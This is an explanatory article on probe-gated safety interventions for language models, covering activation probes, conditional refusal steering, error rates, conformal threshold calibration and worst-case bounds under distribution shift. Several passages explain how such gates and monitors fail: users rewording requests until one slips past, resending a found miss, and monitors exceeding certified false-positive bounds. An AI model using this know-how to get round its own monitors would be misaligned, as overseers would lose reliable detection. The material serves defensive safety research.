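# In-distribution and worst-case guarantees for probe-gated interventions on language models

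## What is a probe-gated intervention?

A probe-gated intervention is a safety mechanism that acts on a language model only when a probe's score crosses a threshold. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The intervention can block the request, push the model's computation toward a refusal, or hand the case to a slower and better classifier. Developers use the technique mainly against misuse. For example, Google DeepMind runs probes for cyber-attack requests in user-facing versions of its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

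### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers called its activation. Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes the activations from the layer below, computes an update and adds it to them. The model uses the activation at the top of the stack to compute probabilities for the next token, then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

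Everything the model computes about a request before answering passes through these activation vectors, so a classifier can check them for signs that the request is harmful. This takes little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a compute saving of six orders of magnitude compared with using a second language model as the monitor.

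Most probes are linear. To train one, a developer collects prompts, labels each as harmful (y = +1) or benign (y = −1), runs them through the unchanged model and stores the activation h at one chosen layer. The probe's score is

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that make the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·s)), small on average. The loss is close to zero when the score has the right sign and a large size, and it grows steadily as the score moves to the wrong side. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

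Activations have thousands of coordinates, often at least as many as there are labelled examples, so a plane can usually separate the two classes almost perfectly. When it separates them completely, doubling w always lowers the loss, so training has no finite solution. To prevent this, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, add the standard penalty on the squared length of w and choose its strength on held-out validation data.

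A prompt has many token positions, but the gate needs a single score. Gao and colleagues read only the last token. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling and found that the last token was consistently poor for their task, recognising high-stakes conversations. Plain and weighted averages over all tokens did better, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. In very long prompts, however, an average can dilute one harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that take a maximum instead.

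### What the gate can trigger

The gate fires if the score, or its sigmoid, exceeds a threshold τ. The action it triggers is chosen separately.

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates, without changing its weights. The simplest form replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a steering vector and α is a strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of the opposite.

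A linear probe also makes it possible to calculate the smallest edit that brings the score to a target. Moving h a distance α along the direction of w changes the score by α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The shortest move from a score s to a target g is therefore α = (g − s)/‖w‖. If the score is 3, the target is 0 and ‖w‖ = 2, the activation moves 1.5 units in the direction opposite to w. If the score already meets the target, the activation does not move, so the rule also acts as the gate. Gao and colleagues use this formula to set the steering strength for each input. LiSeCo, a steering method that comes with a theorem, is also based on making the smallest sufficient edit.

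Blocking needs no edit, because the system stops and returns a refusal. Escalation sends the request on for further review. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes the request if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a larger language model if the score is in between. With about 8% of cases going to the larger model, the probe and the larger model together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

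### One request from prompt to decision

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built one of the simplest examples, CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Its gate uses a "condition vector" c instead of trained logistic weights. To find c for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories, paired each with an ordinary instruction, recorded the activations, and took the direction along which the centred activations varied most. The gate compares a prompt's activation with c.

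Suppose a user asks Hermes 2 Pro for insults to use against a colleague. During the model's first pass over the prompt, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the layer 7 activation and its projection onto c. The gate opens if the similarity is below 0.048, as it tends to be for harmful prompts in this model. Otherwise, the model answers without intervention. When the gate opens, CAST adds a refusal vector, multiplied by 1.7, at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 in the passes that follow, which affects every token of the answer. CAST checks the prompt only once, so nothing the model writes later can open or close the gate.

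The threshold of 0.048 is specific to this model. For Zephyr, another open model, the harmfulness gate is at layer 2 and fires above 0.558. To find each setting, Lee and colleagues searched over layers, thresholds and directions of comparison (above or below the threshold), and kept the combination that best separated their training prompts.

The test used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that the search had not used. Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.33% of the harmful prompts and 1.00% of the harmless ones. With the refusal vector always on, it refused 98.00% and 91.80%. With the gate, it refused 83.33% and 2.40%. Gated steering therefore produced 66 fewer refusals of harmful prompts than constant steering, and 447 fewer refusals of harmless ones. These refusal rates are for the whole mechanism and do not show how often the gate fired, because the model refuses some prompts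 unaided and steering can fail after the gate has opened.

Later designs gate more finely. DSAS scales the steering at each token by a probe's output. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate for each neuron, meaning a single coordinate of the activation. The gate applies the edit only if that coordinate reliably separates the two concepts and its current value looks more like the unwanted one. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, the share of toxic continuations fell from 6.52% without steering to 3.52% with DSAS alone and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. Each steered figure is the best from a sweep over steering strengths, under a fixed limit on lost fluency and knowledge.

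### Why not steer every input?

A model that refuses nine in ten harmless requests is useless, and refusal is only the most visible problem with intervening when no correction is needed. Fereidouni and colleagues point out that any such edit moves an activation away from the values the model normally produces, which can harm fluency and accuracy.

The size of the harm varies a good deal. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied always-on steering in four models and seven behaviours. He chose steering strengths that kept the loss on three capability benchmarks within a set limit, then tested the same strengths on fresh data. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings both preserved the change in behaviour and stayed within the limit; with 3 points, 72.7% did. His criterion is strict, because the lower end of a confidence interval must meet the threshold,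 and some of the failures may be sampling noise. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found much less damage, with accuracy on two knowledge tests typically changing by less than 5%.

A misplaced gate brings back the loss of capability that gating is meant to prevent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that corrects tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, and steering them lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 16 points. Steering for compassion with the same method left capabilities largely intact.

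A gate's main demonstrated benefit can be that it leaves benign inputs alone. *REACT* (2026), which steers a model's written reasoning, credits its gate mainly with avoiding needless edits and does not claim that the gate predicts fine-grained risk. Its variants fired on 0.80% to 9.20% of benign prompts.

### Counting a gate's errors

Imagine a service that receives 100,000 requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

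| | Gate fires | Gate does not fire | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,074 | 98,926 | 100,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests on which the gate fires, here 75%. The other 25% are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests on which it fires, here 1%. The gate's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. If a gate fires on high scores and its threshold is lowered, each rate rises or stays the same.

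Precision is the share of firings that hit a harmful request: 75 out of 1,074, or about 7%. Roughly thirteen interventions in fourteen land on someone who asked for nothing wrong. Neither error rate reveals this, because precision depends on how common harm is. With π for the share of harmful requests, TPR and FPR for the two rates, the formula that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies to monitors of language models reads

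precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

On a test set that is half harmful and half benign, the same gate would have a precision of almost 99%. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their evaluation sets this way, which is reasonable for comparing probes but doesn't show how precise they would be in use. When harm is rare, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and has a 1% false-positive rate. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack and 8.3% when one in 1,000 is. In the latter case, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%.

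If we take CAST's results at face value, the same arithmetic implies that the mechanism would make the model refuse 64 more harmful requests and about 1,400 more benign ones out of these 100,000.

Researchers often summarize a probe's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their absolute values. This makes it useful for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. But it is a poor guide to how well a gate will work, because it averages the true-positive rate over every possible false-positive rate, and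 a gate operates at only one. A probe could catch no harmful cases at false-positive rates below 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Real probes show a milder version of the gap. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development sets, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases on the test sets at a 1% false-positive rate. Accuracy can also mislead. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting safety classifiers reason before answering raised their overall accuracy, but one classifier's detection rate for unsafe text at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%.

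The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the action the gate triggers. According to *Reasoning's Razor*, deployed classifiers often need a rate below 1%, since a false alarm there blocks a legitimate user. If the gate only passes the request to a second classifier, a false alarm uses some computing time, and McKenzie and colleagues consider rates of 20 to 40% workable for such a first filter.

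To choose the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used to train the probe. One option is to limit the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 benign calibration prompts and a limit of 1%, the operator sets the threshold so that at most ten of the prompts score above it. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a limit of this kind for the gate in *REINS*, a method for steering models toward refusal. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

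### Two claims about the same gate

Once an operator has set the threshold and measured the error rates, two claims are available, and they are easy to run together.

An in-distribution guarantee covers the gate's error rates over many requests from the same source as the calibration set. CAST's test on 950 unseen prompts is evidence for this kind of guarantee. It indicates how well the mechanism will do on further prompts from the same two collections, and a larger test would make the estimate more precise.

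The other is that the gate works on every input in some stated range, including a request that a user has reworded five times until it got through. A gate can have a low average error rate and still fail completely on that request, because rare inputs barely affect an average. Testing more prompts from the same two collections would not show whether the gate works on such inputs either, since those collections may never contain them.

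## What does a guarantee on the tuning distribution promise?

When Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 500 harmless prompts, the model refused 12 of them. By a standard statistical calculation, the refusal rate on further prompts from the same collection is probably between 1.2% and 4.2%. This interval describes one finished mechanism, whereas a finite-sample guarantee applies to the rule an operator uses to set the threshold. The operator knows the guaranteed bound before collecting any data, and it holds however good or bad the probe is.

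The difference matters most when the operator uses the same examples to pick the threshold and to estimate the error rate, because the threshold is fitted to those examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compared ordinary thresholds with conformal ones, which come with a finite-sample guarantee, for language models that act as classifiers. With a 1% false-positive target and test data from the same distribution, the ordinary thresholds missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and the overshoot reached 3.0 points with Claude. The conformal thresholds stayed within the target. In the paper's example of an email filter, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5% means that analysts review 750 legitimate emails a day instead of 500.

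### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from n calibration examples and an error limit α (an unrelated use of the letter that stood for steering strength above). Each example i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) between 0 and 1, which depends on a setting λ and never rises as λ increases. For false alarms, λ is simply the threshold. The loss is 1 if a benign prompt scores above the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and raising the threshold can only remove false alarms. The operator chooses the smallest λ for which

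(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next example is then at most α if that example is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Examples are exchangeable if shuffling all n + 1 of them would leave their joint probability unchanged, as is true of independent draws from a single source. The theorem also requires a setting at which every loss is at most α, such as a threshold so high that the gate never fires.

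The proof compares the real rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the loss on the next example. The hypothetical rule chooses λ′, the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The real rule counts the unseen loss as 1, its largest possible value, so the λ it chooses is never smaller than λ′. The loss on the next example is therefore no larger than it would be at λ′. The order of the examples doesn't affect λ′. Under exchangeability, the next example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss, which is at most α.

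With 1,000 benign calibration prompts and a 1% limit, the rule requires (k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.01, where k is the number of prompts that score above the threshold. At most nine can do so, so the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new benign prompt then triggers the gate only if it ranks among the top ten of all 1,001, which has probability 10/1,001, just under 1%. If ten calibration prompts were allowed above the threshold, they would be exactly 1% of the calibration set, but the probability for a new prompt would be 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. With fewer than 99 benign prompts, only a gate that never fires meets the limit.

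This argument does not depend on what the scores mean. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even for scores that are random noise, and that the quality of the scores determines only whether the result is useful. A probe that outputs random numbers would pass this calibration, but it would fire on about 1% of harmful prompts, the same rate as on benign ones.

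### The rate of a single threshold

The 1% is an average over the random draws of both the next prompt and the 1,000 calibration prompts. An operator usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold. That threshold has a fixed false-positive rate on the source distribution, which may be above 1%.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this realised rate, a result they credit to the statistician Vladimir Vovk. If no two scores tie, the rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. In the example this is Beta(10, 991), which has a mean of 1.0%. For 95% of calibration sets, the rate falls between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%, which means about 500 to 1,700 false alarms among the imagined service's 99,900 benign requests. The rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets.

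"A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification" gives a rule of thumb that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. With that many examples and a 10% error limit, the realised error rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. At a 1% limit, 1,000 examples leave much more variation relative to the limit. Using 10,000 benign prompts narrows the range to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

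### Bounds that hold with high probability

An operator who needs assurance about the threshold in use can ask for a stronger bound, under which the true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) obtains this bound by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds α. The operator may use a threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis on the calibration data.

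The evidence is a p-value, here the probability of seeing the observed number of false alarms or fewer if the true rate were exactly 1%. For 1,000 prompts, it is 2.9% with four false alarms and 6.6% with five. With δ = 5%, a threshold may therefore have at most four false alarms.

The more thresholds the operator tests, the more likely one is to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates, which makes each test much harder to pass. Fixed sequence testing instead runs each test at the full level δ. The operator decides the order in advance, for instance from the highest threshold down, and stops at the first failure. The operator may then use the same data to choose among the thresholds that passed.

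The table compares three rules for 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% limit, assuming that no scores tie.

| Rule | Calibration prompts above the threshold | Average realised rate | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Match 1% on the calibration set | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| High-probability bound, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

The stricter bound halves the average false-positive rate, but it requires a higher threshold, which usually means more misses. It also needs more data. The operator needs at least 299 benign calibration prompts to certify a 1% limit at δ = 5%, even if none of them triggers the gate.

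Neyman–Pearson classification in statistics uses the same kind of bound, limiting one type of error and then minimising the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes an "umbrella algorithm" that sets a threshold for any classifier with a numerical score, including logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies the algorithm to text classification.

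Each of these bounds concerns a single class, so it doesn't depend on how common the other class is. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves. When the positive class is twice as common as the negative one, the threshold that minimises total errors flags 25.7% of negatives. The threshold that limits false positives to 5% doesn't change with the class ratio. An increase in harmful requests can therefore raise a gate's precision, but it doesn't invalidate a bound on false alarms as long as the distribution of benign requests stays the same.

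*Learn then Test* also works when raising the setting can either increase or decrease the loss. Conformal risk control doesn't work in that case, because its expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. This matters for an operator who tunes the steering strength along with the threshold, because stronger steering may prevent harmful answers up to a point and then ruin the text.

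The system in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks medical summaries written by a language model. To find omissions, it flags a sentence in the source document only if the sentence scores high enough on both importance and absence from the summary. The paper shows that if a developer calibrates the importance threshold alone and then adds the absence check, the system flags fewer true omissions and the bound on missed omissions can fail. Bedi and colleagues therefore test pairs of thresholds from a grid of 441. The same problem arises when a second probe has to confirm the first before an intervention. The extra condition cannot add false alarms, but it can add misses, so a bound on misses has to cover both probes together.

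All of these bounds depend on the calibration data resembling the data in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies activation monitors for language-model agents, reports a case where a monitor with a certified threshold exceeded its false-positive bound. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate was 8.92%, but the monitor fired on 18.67% of benign test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so a mismatch between the two sets is a more likely explanation than bad luck. Some conformal methods allow for limited shifts of this kind, but they need further assumptions.

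### Misses need their own bound

Limiting false positives does not limit how many harmful requests the gate misses, and a conformal threshold does not improve the probe's ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To bound misses, the operator needs calibration examples of such harmful requests and a threshold low enough that the gate fires on nearly all of them.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this approach to a different kind of gate, a general-purpose language model that judges requests according to a written instruction. Many hosted models return only a verdict, with no score to set a threshold on. The method therefore searches for an instruction that lets through as many benign requests as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks certifiably below α.

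A method can bound both errors at once if the probe is good enough. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses probes to predict when a robot controlled by a neural network is about to fail. It applies *Learn then Test* to two risks together, the false-alarm rate and the share of failures the probe doesn't catch early. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it picks the one that catches the most failures early. If none passes, the method returns no threshold. This can happen when the probe is too weak to meet both limits or when there are too few examples to certify them.

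For misuse, a bound on misses is harder to rely on than a bound on false alarms. The bound on misses requires future harmful requests to be exchangeable with the harmful examples in the calibration set, but people who want to get past a gate word their requests to evade it. The bound on false alarms depends on harmless requests, and ordinary users have no such reason to change how they write.

### Subgroups and individual users

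The bounds so far are marginal, so they average over everyone. Suppose security researchers send 2% of a service's benign requests, and the gate fires on half of those and on nobody else's. Its false-positive rate is 1%, but the service is close to useless for the researchers. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which a method that is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10% meets a 90% target.

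If the operator can tell which group a request belongs to, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which gives a group-conditional guarantee. With a 1% limit, this requires at least 99 benign examples from every group, or 299 for the high-probability version described above. The method can't protect a group that nobody thought to define. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a guarantee for each possible input is impossible in general without further assumptions.

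False-alarm rates can also vary between users, even when the average is 1%. Someone who writes malware signatures for a living sends similar prompts every day, so if one triggers the gate, the next probably will too. Another user may never see a false alarm.

### Tokens, texts and templates

A gate that checks every token has many chances to fire during a single response. At a false-positive rate of 1% per token, the probability that it fires at least once in a 200-token response would be 87% if the tokens were independent. They aren't, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the true probability could be much lower and can't be calculated from the per-token bound alone.

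The dependence between tokens in a text also undermines the calibration. A thousand tokens from ten texts carry far less information than a thousand tokens from a thousand texts, and the next response won't be a random draw from the pooled tokens. Exchangeability is plausible between whole texts, so the operator should calibrate on one number per text, which is the maximum score for a gate that fires on high scores. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* does this for robots. It sets the threshold from the highest score in each successful run, which bounds the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run.

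Even whole texts may not be independent samples. In the ST-Web test setting of *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the benign calibration cases came from only 23 templates, each expressing one user intent. The analysis counts templates as the independent units. Certifying a false-positive limit of 10% would have required at least 29 templates, and a limit of 5% would have required 59, so neither limit could be certified, however well the monitor worked.

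### A worked case: value-filtered decoding

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often a gate disturbs a response that would have been safe anyway. The gate is triggered by a value estimate, which is the predicted probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. A nonlinear probe, a small three-layer network, computes this estimate from the model's hidden states.

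At each step, the system draws a token from the model and keeps it if the estimated value with that token added is at least c. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that meets this threshold. If none does, it keeps the candidate with the highest estimated value. The relative probabilities of tokens that meet the threshold don't change.

If the value estimate were exact, calibration would be unnecessary. When a model responds safely to a prompt 90% of the time, the initial odds of an unsafe response are 1 to 9. Among responses that end up safe, these odds change like a gambler's stake in a fair game as the text grows, so the probability that they ever rise by a factor of m or more is at most 1/m. For the value to fall below the threshold c = 0.1, the odds must rise above 9 to 1, an increase by a factor of 81. The filter would therefore disturb at most about 1.2%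 of safe responses to this prompt.

Because a trained probe makes errors and the fair-game property can fail, Einbinder and colleagues calibrate c. They generate responses to 1,000 held-out prompts, keep the safe ones (79 to 86%, depending on the dataset), and record the lowest value estimate in each text. The filter would have changed a text exactly when this minimum is below c. They then choose the largest c that respects the limit α. With 860 safe texts and a 5% limit, for example, 42 minima may fall below c. This guarantees that the probability of the filter changing any part of a safe response is at most α.

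In their tests on three sets of prompts, the rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to α across the whole range of α. The table shows how the filter affected safety on two of the sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. The standard errors are about 1 to 3 percentage points.

| Limit α | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
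| No filter | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 15.0% |

At a 5% limit, the filter made no measurable difference to safety on either set. Safety clearly improved on both sets only at limits of 45% or more, where the filter changed over half of all responses. The probe was a good classifier by the usual measure, with an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.96 when averaged over each quarter of a response. Still, Einbinder and colleagues' method preserved far more of the original text than the three alternatives they compared it with, all of which changed every response.

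An unnecessary intervention can make a response less safe. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested legal alternatives. With the filter on at a limit of 25%, a different token led to a response that began to describe how to build one. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering cannot reduce the average safety of responses, but the proof assumes an exact value estimate, and individual responses can become less safe even when the average does not.

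The guarantee also depends on who decides what "safe" means. A language model labelled the responses for both calibration and testing, and it agreed with the researchers on 91.4% of the 280 examples they checked. If it wrongly labels a response unsafe, that response drops out of the calibration set, and the 5% limit doesn't cover similar responses. Bedi and colleagues state that their own bounds hold with respect to the calibration labels, and they recommend calibrating on clinicians' labels when clinicians' definition of an error is the one that counts.

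## What would a worst-case guarantee have to cover?

Worst-case risk is the largest risk over a stated set. For a gate, the risk is usually a miss rate or a false-positive rate, and the set can contain probability distributions or individual inputs.

A claim that a gate is "safe in the worst case" is meaningless unless it specifies which inputs or input distributions it covers. If it covers only the calibration distribution, the worst-case risk is the in-distribution error rate. If it covers every possible text, a single missed request makes the worst-case miss rate 100%, because a gate either fires on an input or doesn't.

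### From one distribution to every input

The sets in common use range from a single distribution to every input. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe three approaches to decisions under uncertainty that correspond to parts of this range. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and minimises the average loss. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and minimises the loss at the worst value in a set. Distributionally robust optimization lies between them and minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a set. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the worst average loss over distributions never exceeds the worst loss over all inputs, as *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) notes.

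A guarantee that covers every subgroup on a list is one step stronger than a guarantee for a single distribution. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water. The standard classifier was right on 97.3% of test images overall, but on only 60.0% in the worst of four groups defined by bird and background. Training for the worst group, with a strong penalty on large weights, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

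Sagawa and colleagues define worst-case risk over all mixtures of the groups. This equals the risk on the worst single group, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. An operator who bounds the miss rate separately for cyber-attack, weapons and harassment requests has therefore covered every change in their proportions. New slang for weapons is a change within a group, so these bounds don't cover it.

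The next set contains all distributions near the calibration one. Defining it requires a measure of distance and a radius, but no list of groups. A radius of zero leaves only the calibration distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that training with a large radius can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible distributions.

The stronger guarantees cover every input in a set, however rarely it occurs. One such set is every text that someone can make by adding at most 20 tokens to a given request. The strongest guarantee covers every possible input. A gate that always fires misses no harmful text, so a bound on misses is useful only alongside a limit on false alarms. Proving such a bound for a useful gate would also require an exact definition of which texts are harmful.

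### Two bounds for nearby distributions

Suppose a gate misses 0.1% of harmful requests under P, the distribution behind the calibration set. In use, harmful requests follow another distribution, Q.

The likelihood-ratio bound assumes that no request is more than Γ times as likely under Q as under P, so Q(x) ≤ Γ·P(x) for every request x. The miss rate is the total probability of the requests that the gate misses. Summing over those requests gives

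miss rate on Q = Σ Q(x) ≤ Γ · Σ P(x) = Γ × miss rate on P.

With Γ = 50, a miss rate of 0.1% can grow to at most 5%. It reaches 5% if the shift makes every missed request 50 times as likely.

This bound also covers subgroups that nobody has listed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the distributions in such a set as subsets that cover only a fraction of the training data. If traffic narrows to a subgroup that used to make up 2% of it, each request in the subgroup becomes 50 times as likely, so Γ = 50 covers every subgroup of at least that size. The security researchers in the earlier example had a false-positive rate of 50% against an average of 1%, which is the highest rate the bound allows.

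The other bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of requests. The missed requests are one such set, so

miss rate on Q ≤ miss rate on P + TV(P, Q).

If new kinds of request replace 2% of harmful traffic and the rest keeps its old distribution, the distance between the old and new distributions of harmful traffic is at most 2%. The miss rate is then at most 2.1%, even if the gate misses every new request. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the same result for conformal prediction, where coverage (the share of cases in which the predicted set contains the right answer) falls by at most the radius.

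The additive and likelihood-ratio bounds can each be useless where the other works. No finite Γ covers the 2% of new requests, because a request that had no chance of occurring under P has an infinite likelihood ratio. When traffic narrows to a 2% subgroup, the total variation distance is 98%, so the additive bound is useless, but the likelihood-ratio bound still gives 5%.

The table shows how much the 0.1% miss rate implies for each set.

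| Stated set | Worst-case miss rate |
|---|---|
| The calibration distribution | 0.1% |
| Ten listed subgroups of equal size | At most 1% |
| Every distribution with a likelihood ratio of at most 50 | At most 5% |
| Every distribution within a total variation distance of 2% | At most 2.1% |
| Every harmful request with up to 20 added tokens | Needs a separate proof |
| Every harmful input | 100%, because the gate misses at least one |

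An operator can also use the bounds to set a stricter threshold. To keep the miss rate at or below 1% for every shift up to Γ = 50, the miss rate on the calibration distribution must be at most 0.02%. With fewer than 4,999 harmful examples, conformal risk control can meet that limit only by making the gate fire on everything. For shifts within a total variation distance of 0.5%, a calibration miss rate of at most 0.5% is enough.

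Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use a similar idea to construct prediction sets whose coverage nearly holds for every test distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The distance is hard to choose because it depends on data that don't exist yet. Cauchois and colleagues estimate how much shift to expect, but for misuse such an estimate could easily be wrong, since someone trying to get past the gate has no reason to stay within the range of past shifts.

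### What zero misses can show

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 harmful requests at random and the gate catches all of them. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.1% that is just under 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

At a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss in the next 1,000 harmful requests is 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The larger number of queries can therefore produce failures that didn't appear in testing, even if the distribution hasn't changed. To bound the miss rate at one in a billion with 95% confidence, a tester would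 need to run about three billion harmful requests without a miss.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from a small test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases. A probe's score might serve the same purpose for a gate, because it shows how close each caught request came to being missed.

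These forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit. If a random query stays below some level of risk with probability q, then all n queries stay below it with probability qⁿ, and at least one exceeds it with probability 1 − qⁿ. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the queries are independent draws.

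Someone who selects the inputs breaks this assumption. A user who finds one request that the gate misses can send it a million times, and the gate will miss it every time. The 0.1% bound still holds for random requests, but it doesn't apply to this user. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the user has raised the request's probability from perhaps one in a trillion to 1, so Γ is a trillion.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study very small failure probabilities because a shift can make rare inputs much more common. If a gate has a miss rate of one in a billion, a shift that makes inputs up to a million times more common (Γ = 1,000,000) could raise that rate to at most 0.1%. But ordinary sampling finds no failures whether their probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, so it can't distinguish the two.

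Wu and Hilton tested two alternatives to ordinary sampling on models with one to four layers. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare output. Both did better than ordinary sampling for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be as hard as attacking the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. All these methods produce estimates, which can be too low.

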